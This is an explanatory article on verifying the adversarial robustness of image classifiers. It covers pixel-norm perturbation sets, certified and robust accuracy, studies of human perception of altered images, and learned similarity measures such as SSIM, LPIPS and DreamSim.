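# Verifying the robustness of AI models: distances that match human perception, comparison across architectures, and scalable verification with tighter bounds

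## What a robustness claim says, and the three challenges

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "red light" or "green light". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A network can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its answer when someone alters a photograph so slightly that a human viewer would not care. A classifier is robust to the extent that such alterations do not change its answer. Robustness verification is the field that tries to prove mathematically that they cannot change it, rather than check on samples.

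Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a network that correctly labels a red traffic light in a dashboard camera image, but labels it green when a single pixel is turned green. They grant that the case is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) collects similar cases from medicine, including a patient record whose classification changes from positive to negative after two misspellings. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The name is historical and applies even when nobody intended the change, as with accidental misspellings in medical records.

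### Local robustness

To turn the traffic-light case into a claim that a program can prove or refute, one has to fix a model f, an input x, a distance between inputs, and a radius ε. The distance and the radius together determine the perturbation set, which contains every changed version x′ of the input with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The model is locally robust at x if it gives one answer on the whole of that set:

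for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(f, x′) = label(f, x).

Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition also requires that answer to be the true label, while Huang and colleagues require only that the label stay the same. The two definitions agree on inputs that the model classifies correctly. But under Huang and colleagues' definition, a useless classifier that labels every input "red light" is locally robust everywhere.

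*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) relays an argument by Leino and colleagues that no useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. If a classifier gives more than one label, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between labels. Robustness claims therefore concern particular inputs, or a share of the inputs in a test set.

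In practice the distance is nearly always a pixel norm, a number computed from pixel differences alone. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 takes the root of the summed squares, and L∞ takes the largest single change. These norms can give opposite rankings of which of two changes is smaller. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, flipping one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both L2 and L∞, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives 2.8 in L2 and only 0.1 in L∞. A guarantee for an L∞ radius of 0.1 therefore covers the faint overall shift but not the flipped pixel, while a guarantee for an L2 radius of 1 covers the flipped pixel but not the shift. Two papers that both report "robustness at radius 0.5" may be making largely unrelated claims if they use different norms.

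In Huang and colleagues' formal definition, an altered input is an adversarial example only if the network changes its label and a person would not. No program can show a person infinitely many images, so researchers usually assume that any two images within a very small norm distance look the same, and everything a verifier later proves depends on that assumption.

### Neurons, ReLU and the margin

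A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), returns the sum unchanged if it is zero or more and returns zero otherwise. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network small enough to compute by hand, with two inputs, two layers of two neurons, and two output scores:

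- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The label is whichever output has the higher score. For the input (1, 0), both neurons in the first layer return 1, the next two return 4 and 1, and the scores are 4 and −9, so the label is 1.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If label 1 is correct here, the margin is 13. Moving the input to (0.5, 0.5) reduces z₂ and z₄ to zero, changes the scores to 1 and −2, and shrinks the margin to 3. A model is locally robust at a correctly classified input if the smallest margin in the perturbation set is positive. Computing bounds can show this without checking the points one by one.

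The proof for the toy network is short. ReLU never returns a negative number, so y₁ is at least zero, y₂ is at most zero, and the margin cannot be negative for any input. The margin can be zero, which is a tie, but Kwiatkowska and Zhang count a tie as a pass. Real networks can rarely be verified this simply. Many of their neurons are active in one part of the perturbation set and inactive in another. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons gives the network a different linear formula, and the number of patterns can double with every such neuron.

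### Enclosing the maximum safe radius

The maximum safe radius of an input is the largest radius at which the input is locally robust, which is the distance to the nearest point where the label changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe computing it as intractable, so researchers usually bound it from below and above.

An attack is a search for an adversarial example, often by following the gradient of the network's output towards a wrong answer. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.12, the maximum safe radius is at most 0.12. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a set. If it proves robustness at radius 0.05, the maximum safe radius is at least 0.05. The exact value between these bounds is unknown, though a better attack or verifier may narrow the range. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, and if a verifier stops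 without a proof, the network may still be robust at the radius tested.

The upper figure shows only that a failure exists. If one image at distance 0.12 fails, every larger perturbation set contains a failure, so the robustness property is false from that distance on. Most images at that distance may still get the right label. Wang and colleagues write the condition for their upper bound as though every perturbation beyond it produced a wrong answer, which one failing image does not establish.

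Some methods tighten both the lower and upper bounds as they run. Huang and colleagues describe DeepGame, which treats the search as a game in which one player picks features of the image and the other perturbs them. A user can stop it at any time and read the current bounds. Other methods use random sampling to estimate how often the model fails inside the perturbation set, instead of analysing the worst case. Wang and colleagues classify these as probabilistic robustness methods. An estimated failure rate of one in a million may be reassuring when the threat is sensor noise, but much less so when an attacker is deliberately searching for failures.

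The same two-sided reasoning applies to the share of a whole test set that a model classifies correctly and robustly for a fixed distance and radius. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks. It is an upper bound on the true share, because stronger attacks might break more images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since it counts only the images for which a verifier has proved that the answer is correct and locally robust. For example, if a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, attacks break 250 of those, and a verifier proves 580, then robust accuracy is 65%, certified accuracy is 58%, and 70 images remain undecided.

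Huang and colleagues cite an early certified result. Wong and Kolter trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and proved that its test error would stay below 5.8% under any attack within an L∞ radius of 0.1, which means a certified accuracy above 94.2%. The proof is impressive, but it covers only small grey images of ten digits and one distance measure.

### Three challenges from one survey

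Huang and colleagues surveyed 202 papers, most of them published after 2017. The peer-reviewed version of their survey appeared in *Computer Science Review* in August 2020 and ends with eleven challenges for future research. Three of them correspond to the parts of a robustness claim described above: the distance that defines the perturbation set, the use of robustness figures to compare models, and the gap between what is true and what a verifier can prove.

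**"Distance Metrics closer to Human Perception".** In their survey, Huang and colleagues argue that a smaller distance between two inputs should ideally mean that they look more alike to a person. Human perception is hard to measure, so researchers fall back on the well-known norms. As evidence that these may not be good enough, the survey cites Lu and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples found under L2 or L∞ need not be physically realisable. Huang and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from image processing, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), once there are faster ways to compute them. They add that most verification and attack techniques work with any distance that is efficient to compute. That condition matters for SSIM, because they attribute its limited use to slow computation and the difficulty of obtaining gradients.

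Velasquez, Ewetz and colleagues made the same complaint more bluntly in *Security for AI*, a report from a 2022 meeting of the US National Science Foundation's security programme. They wrote that norms are convenient mathematically but have "no effective basis in terms of measuring distances between inputs". They wanted proofs of robustness to use measures that come from the application, which for images means measures of visual perception.

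The call for a way to compare architectures appears under the heading **"Improvement to Robustness"**. When a conventional verifier finds a counterexample in a piece of software, an engineer can usually repair the fault. It is much less clear what to do when a verifier finds an adversarial example in a deep neural network (DNN). One can add the example to the training data, but Huang and colleagues worry that this biases the network towards the regions where such examples were found. As a pragmatic alternative, they propose "a set of quantitative metrics to compare the robustness of DNNs with different architectures". An architecture here means, for instance, the number and types of hidden layers. A designer could use the metrics to diagnose a network and choose a better architecture, and the next step would be to automate that choice.

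Such metrics are hard to find because verifiers and attacks only bound the safe radius. If network A has a higher certified accuracy than network B, A may be more robust, or the verifier may produce tighter bounds on networks built like A. Robust accuracy has a similar problem, since an attack can work better on one architecture than on another.

**"Scalable Verification with Tighter Bounds".** Huang and colleagues report in their survey that constraint solvers, which encode the network exactly and search for a violation, could not handle state-of-the-art networks. Methods based on over-approximation, which enclose the network's possible outputs in a simpler and larger set, could handle bigger networks but gave loose bounds. A loose bound is correct but may be too weak to prove robustness. For example, if the smallest margin over a perturbation set is 0.4 and the method can show only that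 it is at least −0.2, the input is robust but the method cannot prove it. By the survey's count, methods that compute one-sided bounds worked with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, at a time when leading networks had millions. Huang and colleagues attribute this limit to the networks' complex structure and large number of real-valued parameters. They suggest abstraction and refinement as a possible way forward. This technique, from the verification of concurrent systems, starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where the coarse model fails to settle the question.

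### Two meanings of "black box"

The survey calls for comparing robustness across different architectures, in a setting where the designer owns the network. It doesn't mention models whose internals are inaccessible. Later accounts obscure this; for example, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of research on explanation, lists the same challenges but describes this one as comparing "the robustness of black-box AI models across various architectures".

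"Black box" has two senses, and a model can fit one without the other. In the literature on explanation, it usually means opaque. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) quotes Guidotti's description of models that provide "hardly any mechanisms to explore and understand their behavior", and Huang and colleagues use the term this way for neural networks in general. In the literature on attacks, it concerns access. Velasquez and colleagues apply it to models that an attacker can query but whose parameters the attacker cannot see. A network with published weights is therefore a black box only in the first sense, since a verifier can read every number in it, while a simple ten-line decision rule becomes one in the second sense if outsiders can reach it only through a web interface. *Explainable AI (XAI)* uses "black-box" for opaque models elsewhere in its text, so the word probably adds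 no condition on access here either.

Many companies nevertheless offer their models only as a service, so outsiders can query a model but cannot see its weights. They can still find upper bounds with attacks, either by trying many inputs or by training a substitute model and transferring its adversarial examples. But they cannot compute lower bounds with the verifiers described so far, which need the weights.

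### Why the distance matters for explanation too

Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, following industries such as aviation and car-making. Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer shows an authority that the product behaves correctly. When the product later does something unexpected, investigators must be able to explain why.

In certification, the distance determines which images the proof covers. Huang and colleagues argue that distances also matter for explanation, because they enter the objectives on which networks are trained, and a network trained with one notion of difference will be hard to explain to people who tell objects apart by another. They also cite an observation by Yosinski and colleagues that the images gradient-based methods synthesise to explain a network do not resemble natural images. The argument about training objectives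 is more a conjecture than a finding, since the survey reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the distance.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that many popular explanation methods score the features of an input by how much each contributed to the decision, and that a small perturbation of the input can change these scores. As a remedy, they describe looking for a set of features that guarantees the decision no matter how the remaining features vary. To prove such a guarantee over a limited range of variation, one must again specify how far the remaining features may move and what distance measure to use.

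## Pixel norms and what people see

To a program, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (for red, green and blue), so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. If δ = x′ − x is the difference between a changed image and the original, and δᵢ is its i-th entry, the four common pixel norms are:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0
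- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its L0 value. Some papers count changed pixels rather than changed entries, which can alter the count by a factor of three on colour images.

These distances became standard mostly because they are convenient. Each takes one pass through the image to compute. All except L0 have gradients almost everywhere, so an attack can step towards a wrong answer and then return to the permitted set with a simple operation. For L∞ this operation is clipping, which limits the change in each entry to at most ε in either direction. Verifiers benefit even more, because ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε only requires each number to lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, which is a pair of linear inequalities that a constraint solver can use directly. Researchers call the set of images within a given norm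 distance a ball, although for L∞ it is a box.

### One small image, three changes

Suppose we have a 32-by-32 colour image with values from 0 to 1. We could brighten every value by 8/255 or turn a single black pixel white. If the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, we could also shift the whole pattern sideways by one pixel.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
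| Brighten every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Shift the stripes by one pixel | 3,072 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |

The shifted stripes look the same as before, but the shift has swapped every black and white value. Their L2 distance from the original is 55.4, the largest possible between two images of this size and the same as between an all-black image and an all-white one. A faint overall brightening and a white dot have practically the same L2 distance. The white dot and the shifted stripes have the same L∞ distance, and the stripes and the brightening have the same L0 distance.

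L1 separates all three changes, but a single L1 radius admits both a few bright specks and a faint haze, and either can fool a model. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran L1 attacks at a fixed total budget, with and without a cap on how much any single entry could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less retained a median of 97% of their success, while the median largest change fell by 80%.

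L2 figures also depend on image size. An L2 distance of 1.74 allows an average change of 8/255 per value on a 32-by-32 image, but only about 1/255 on a 224-by-224 image, a common size for larger photographs.

### Errors inside and outside the ball

A ball can contain images that people can see are altered, or would even assign to another class. It can also leave out images that people treat as the same picture, such as the shifted stripes and the results of most small rotations and camera movements. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a small test in which six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes. The masks used a setting that had fooled some models especially often, and the people's average accuracy was above 93% at every difficulty level.

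*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that no choice of radius can avoid both errors. It calls a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than all images of other classes. Pixel norms fail this test. In one example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that nobody can see.

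Let ε* be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. If the distance measure is misaligned at x, people would put some images further away than ε* in the same class as x. Someone then has to choose the radius at which the model should be robust.

- If the radius is below ε*, the model may still misclassify harmless images further out. It is too sensitive.
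- If the radius is ε* or more, the model has to give the nearest image of the other class the same label as x. It is too invariant, because people see a different object and the model does not react.

Tramèr and colleagues call the latter kind of image an invariance adversarial example. ε* also differs from image to image, so a single radius for a whole test set can be too small for some images and too large for others.

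They also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could label any new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. This result need not rule out better distances, because a distance could match human judgments of similarity very well and still fail to meet this demanding definition. The definition requires a photograph of a cat on a sofa to be closer to every other cat photograph than to one of a dog on the same sofa.

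### Digits that change class inside the ball

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed altered images that people would label differently from the originals but models would not. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to be robust at large radii. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that digit to alter the original within the permitted distance. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

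Under L0, the program succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, and the successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under L∞, it succeeded on 21% of the digits within a radius of 0.3 and on 37% within 0.4. Hand editing succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and on 88% at 0.4. A radius of 0.4 is very large, since at 0.5 every image can turn into the same plain grey square, and no model could be robust on images from two different classes.

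One model in the experiment came with a proof that its certified accuracy at radius 0.4 was at least 87%. On the program's 100 altered digits at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. Those digits were made to cross a class boundary, so the 12% doesn't measure the model's performance on typical digits. It does show that the proof, though mathematically correct, guaranteed that the model would keep its answer even on images where people change theirs.

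The more robust models matched people's labels less often. On the L0 images that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the new label 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a model designed for L0 robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, with increasing L∞ radii. The models matched people's labels less often as the radius grew, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model.

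Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and tidy and the test set has no such in-between cases. A model can do well enough on it with crude features. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it works fairly well and remains predictive after changes of 0.4.

### CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255

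Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear on photographs once models became robust enough. Four years later, there was some evidence of it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual test on CIFAR-10 uses an L∞ radius of 8/255. At the start of 2024, the best models labelled almost all unmodified images correctly, but the best robust accuracy was 71%.

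Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They ran 238 training runs with different model sizes, numbers of training images and qualities of synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses (a loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are). For synthetic images of perfect quality, the main formula is

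L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. With unlimited N and D, only the constant E remains. The fit gave E = 0.48, which their conversion from loss to accuracy turns into about 90%. An alternative formula gave E = 0.52, and the same conversion would turn that into about 87%, so the ceiling is uncertain by at least a few points. It is also an extrapolation far beyond any model they trained.

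A model trained with the help of the fitted formulas reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. By one estimate, reaching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best model got wrong under attack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a recognisable object of another class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

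The estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images, 90.46%, assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that nobody labelled. Three people labelled the other 2,629, and their average score works out at about 64%. Because of the assumption, the estimate could not have been lower than 73.7%. The attack also targeted the model rather than people, so a search for images that confuse people might have lowered the figure further. The scaling formula and the labelling both give about 90%, which is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain and the close match may be partly luck.

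The study used only three labellers, all of whom knew its purpose, so it is weak evidence about human vision. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged the small number and put some of the images online as a quiz. No larger replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Fort (2025) reports an anecdote in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He showed a lecture audience two images, one of a house and one of the sea, that had been attacked within 8/255, and gave them a short list of classes. Most saw the house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model did.

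### Larger changes, more people

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much better controlled experiment, which used larger photographs and a different norm. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw 224-by-224-pixel photographs for 0.2 seconds each and chose among nine animal categories. At an L2 radius of 30, attacks computed on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of participants' answers, while attacks computed on an ordinary network had little effect. When the attack on the adversarially trained network aimed at a particular category, participants chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

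This helps explain why people long believed that such changes could not fool human vision. The ball around a photograph contains the images that mislead people, whichever network is attacked. But ordinary networks are so easy to fool that the attack stops at changes that mean nothing to a person. The attack has to alter something that people also rely on only when the network is more robust.

Earlier in 2023, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposed the "crocodile conjecture", that no small change to an image can make a person see an arbitrary other object in it, such as a crocodile in a picture of bananas. Whether Gaziv and colleagues refuted it depends on what counts as small. A radius of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, and random noise of that size does not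 affect people's answers. But it is ten times the network's training radius of 3. The aimed attacks first passed a 10% success rate at a radius of about 9, so the experiment gives little reason to worry about changes within the training radius.

### What people notice

A change to an image can be visible without altering the image's class. Whether visibility matters depends on the threat. It matters to someone trying to get a doctored image past a human reviewer, but a driver does not care whether an altered road sign looks slightly grainy.

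Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each participant saw examples, then judged 50 images: ten photographs, each in its original version and in versions attacked at L∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they identified most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Casual viewers would probably notice less, since the participants knew what to look for. Even so, a change of 8/255 is clearly not invisible on photographs of this size, although papers often treat it as if it were.

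In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) compared four attacks that stop a program from matching two photographs of the same person. The attacks need only query access to the program, and the researchers tested them at several strengths. For each attack, 110 online workers saw one unaltered face and one heavily altered face as examples, then each judged whether ten other faces had been altered. Eleven workers judged each image, and the majority vote determined whether it counted as altered.

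Their results show a loose relation between L2 size and visibility. At its strongest setting, the Bandits attack had an average L2 size of 6.7, and the majority was right on 54% of the images, which is close to guessing. At one of its settings, the NES attack had an average size of 6.6, and the majority was right on 68%. Each figure comes from about 100 images, so differences of this size could partly be noise. The pattern is clearer at the top of the range, where the average size exceeded 11 and the majority was right on at least 95% of the images.

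Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues fault L2 because its relation to human detection is not linear. That seems too strict, since a useful distance only has to rank changes by how visible they are. The stronger objection is that changes of similar L2 size can differ in visibility when they come from different attacks. The team also computed a measure based on structural similarity (SSIM), but it followed L2 so closely that it added almost nothing.

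Studies like these are expensive and hard to compare because each uses its own images, instructions and scoring. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a standard protocol and a web application for running them online, aimed at images altered without a norm limit on the change.

### Is the small ball still a fair test?

Defenders of pixel norms can accept most of these findings. They argue that passing a test within a small pixel-norm ball is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. If a model changes its answer when nobody can see any change in the image, it has failed, whatever the right account of human perception turns out to be. A model that passes may still mishandle rotations, fog or a sticker.

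The argument assumes that every image in the ball still belongs to the original class. If some don't, a model can fail the test by classifying them correctly. Whether the assumption holds depends on the dataset and the radius.

Changes within a radius of 1/255 almost certainly don't alter what people see in the bird photographs. Redgrave and Czajka found that attacks at this radius still cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 73.7% to 0.15%, a failure that can't be blamed on the distance measure.

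At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the condition fails for some images. If the count by Bartoldson and colleagues is about right, 28% of their best model's failures were on images that no longer showed their original class. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Most of the failures were still genuine, so the test remains informative, but 100% is not a sensible goal. The count could also be too low. The attack may have changed the class of some of the 7,371 images on which the model kept its answer, and keeping it would then be a mistake.

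The defence fails on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, where a model with perfect certified accuracy would be provably wrong on most of the hand-edited digits.

The defence also justifies pixel norms only as a test, but researchers use them as a training goal too. The MNIST models trained at radii below 0.1 suggest that such training can make a model worse at something the test does not measure, even when the radius itself is harmless.

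Pixel norms have the advantage that anyone can check them by subtracting one image from another. By doing this, Fort found that a published attack on his defence had exceeded its stated limit of 8/255. The code started each round from the already altered image, so the changes added up over up to 20 rounds and could reach 160/255. The attack's developers confirmed the mistake.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This would help with their own model, but an attack on a different model would produce different invalid images, which people would also have to label. They would prefer attacks that produce only valid images, which would require a program that can detect when an image no longer matches its label.

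## Learned measures of image similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Huang and colleagues suggested as a replacement for pixel norms, uses no learning. Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published it in 2004.

### SSIM

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time, often 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results. In a given window, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average pixel values of the two images and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive when both images get lighter and darker in the same places. SSIM multiplies three terms:

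- luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + C) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C)
- contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + D) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + D)
- structure = (σ₁₂ + D/2) / (σ₁σ₂ + D/2)

The product simplifies to

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C)(2σ₁₂ + D) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C)(σ₁² + σ₂² + D)).

The constants C and D, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the lowest possible score is about −1. Adding 8/255 to every pixel in a window with an average value of 0.5 leaves contrast and structure at 1 and lowers luminance only to 0.998, which fits how little the change would matter to people. But shifting one-pixel stripes sideways by a pixel flips the sign of the covariance and gives a score of about −1, so SSIM handles that example as badly as L2 does.

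The drawbacks that Huang and colleagues saw in SSIM, slow computation and hard-to-obtain gradients, matter little for attacks today. SSIM needs five local averages per pair of images, which takes far less computation than running a modern classifier. The formula also has a gradient everywhere, because C and D keep the denominators positive, and standard software computes it automatically. SSIM is still harder to use in verification, because a limit on it involves ratios of quadratic expressions that couple neighbouring pixels, whereas an L∞ ball is a list of linear inequalities.

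The bigger problem is that SSIM may match human judgments no better than L2 does, at least when the changes to an image include shifts and warps.

### LPIPS

A network that classifies photographs well must respond to visual features that distinguish one thing from another. Differences in those responses might therefore track the differences that people see. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested this idea and built a measure on it called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). To compute it:

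1. Feed both images through the same fixed network, for example AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.
2. Record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet). At each position in the image, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern.
3. Scale each list to length 1. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so a response that is merely stronger overall makes no difference.
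4. Subtract the second image's list from the first's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in a layer, then sum over the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x′))‖₂²,

where aₗₚ(x) is the scaled list for image x at layer l and position p, nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

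The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues took 64-by-64-pixel image patches, made two distorted versions of each, and asked online workers which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and typical errors of image-processing networks. Workers spent about three seconds on each choice. The resulting dataset, BAPPS, contains about 484,000 choices. Small patches rarely show whole objects, so workers compared visible detail rather than meaning.

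For each training example, LPIPS gives two distances, one per distorted version. A small extra network turns these distances into a probability that people prefer the second version, and training adjusts the weights to bring this probability closer to the votes. If the two workers who judged an example disagreed, the target is 0.5. The training program also resets any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in one channel should never reduce the distance between two patches. With AlexNet, about half of the 1,152 weights end up at zero.

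Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting the entire network to fit people's choices. Compared with keeping the network fixed and learning only the channel weights, this raised AlexNet's agreement with people on the kinds of distortion used in training, but lowered it from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real image-processing programs.

### How to score agreement

Each BAPPS test example has five votes. If four people prefer version A, a measure that picks A scores 80% and one that picks B scores 20%. Random guessing scores 50% on average. The human score is the expected score of one person judged against the others. If a share p of people prefer A, that score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% for p = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues plot this as the human ceiling, but a measure can beat it, since one that always picks the majority's choice would score 80% here.

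| Measure | Artificial distortions | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, all channels weighted equally | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned channel weights) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Human score | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

LPIPS closes about three fifths of the gap between L2 and the human score. Most of the gain comes from the pretrained network, and training on the human choices adds less than a point. Networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well as classifiers. The random network scored low, so architecture alone is not enough.

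*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) proposes a measure that uses no neural network and no training on human data. To compare images, it solves a weighted least-squares problem for each one and uses the solution as that image's features.

A high agreement score still doesn't provide a radius, because people only chose which of two versions was closer to the original, and a robustness claim needs a maximum distance. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test that was closer to this question, showing people two patches for one second each and asking whether the patches were the same. Measures that did well on the first test generally did well on this one too, with a correlation of 0.93. That supports the ranking of the measures, but it doesn't establish a single LPIPS value below which changes are invisible.

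### DreamSim and the many kinds of similarity

BAPPS provides little information about whether two whole photographs are alike in pose, layout or the number of objects. Fu and colleagues built DreamSim for such comparisons in 2023. It combines each image's features from three large networks, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, and computes the distance between two images as one minus the cosine similarity of their combined features. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions, while DINO learned from images alone.

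The human data for DreamSim come from NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images. According to *DiffSim* (2024), it contains 20,019 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations. Fu and colleagues adjusted the three networks with a hinge loss, which penalises a triplet unless the variation that people chose is closer to the reference by at least a set margin. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) lists an agreement of 90.8% for the combined networks before this adjustment and 96.2% after it. These figures aren't comparable with the BAPPS scores above, because every NIGHTS triplet has a single correct answer and a measure can therefore reach 100%.

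*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) offers a small independent check, which assumes that two pieces of the same texture should look more alike than a real piece and a generated imitation. Across 10,000 random pairings for each generation method, DreamSim followed this rule more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, another measure based on network features. No people judged these pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about perception.

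A single similarity score also depends on an unstated choice about which aspects of the images count. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether one cares about colour or shape. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a measure that takes a text prompt naming the relevant aspect. The measure was trained on human votes on which of three images is the odd one out in a given respect, and its test set includes the output of 17 image-processing algorithms absent from training. In principle, someone specifying robustness could use such prompts to allow changes in colour, for instance, but not in shape.

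### When the measure itself is fooled

LPIPS and DreamSim rely on neural networks, which have adversarial examples. An attacker can therefore create two images that look alike but are far apart under the measure, or two that look different but are close. A perturbation set built from such a measure could then, like a pixel-norm ball, exclude harmless changes or include images of another class.

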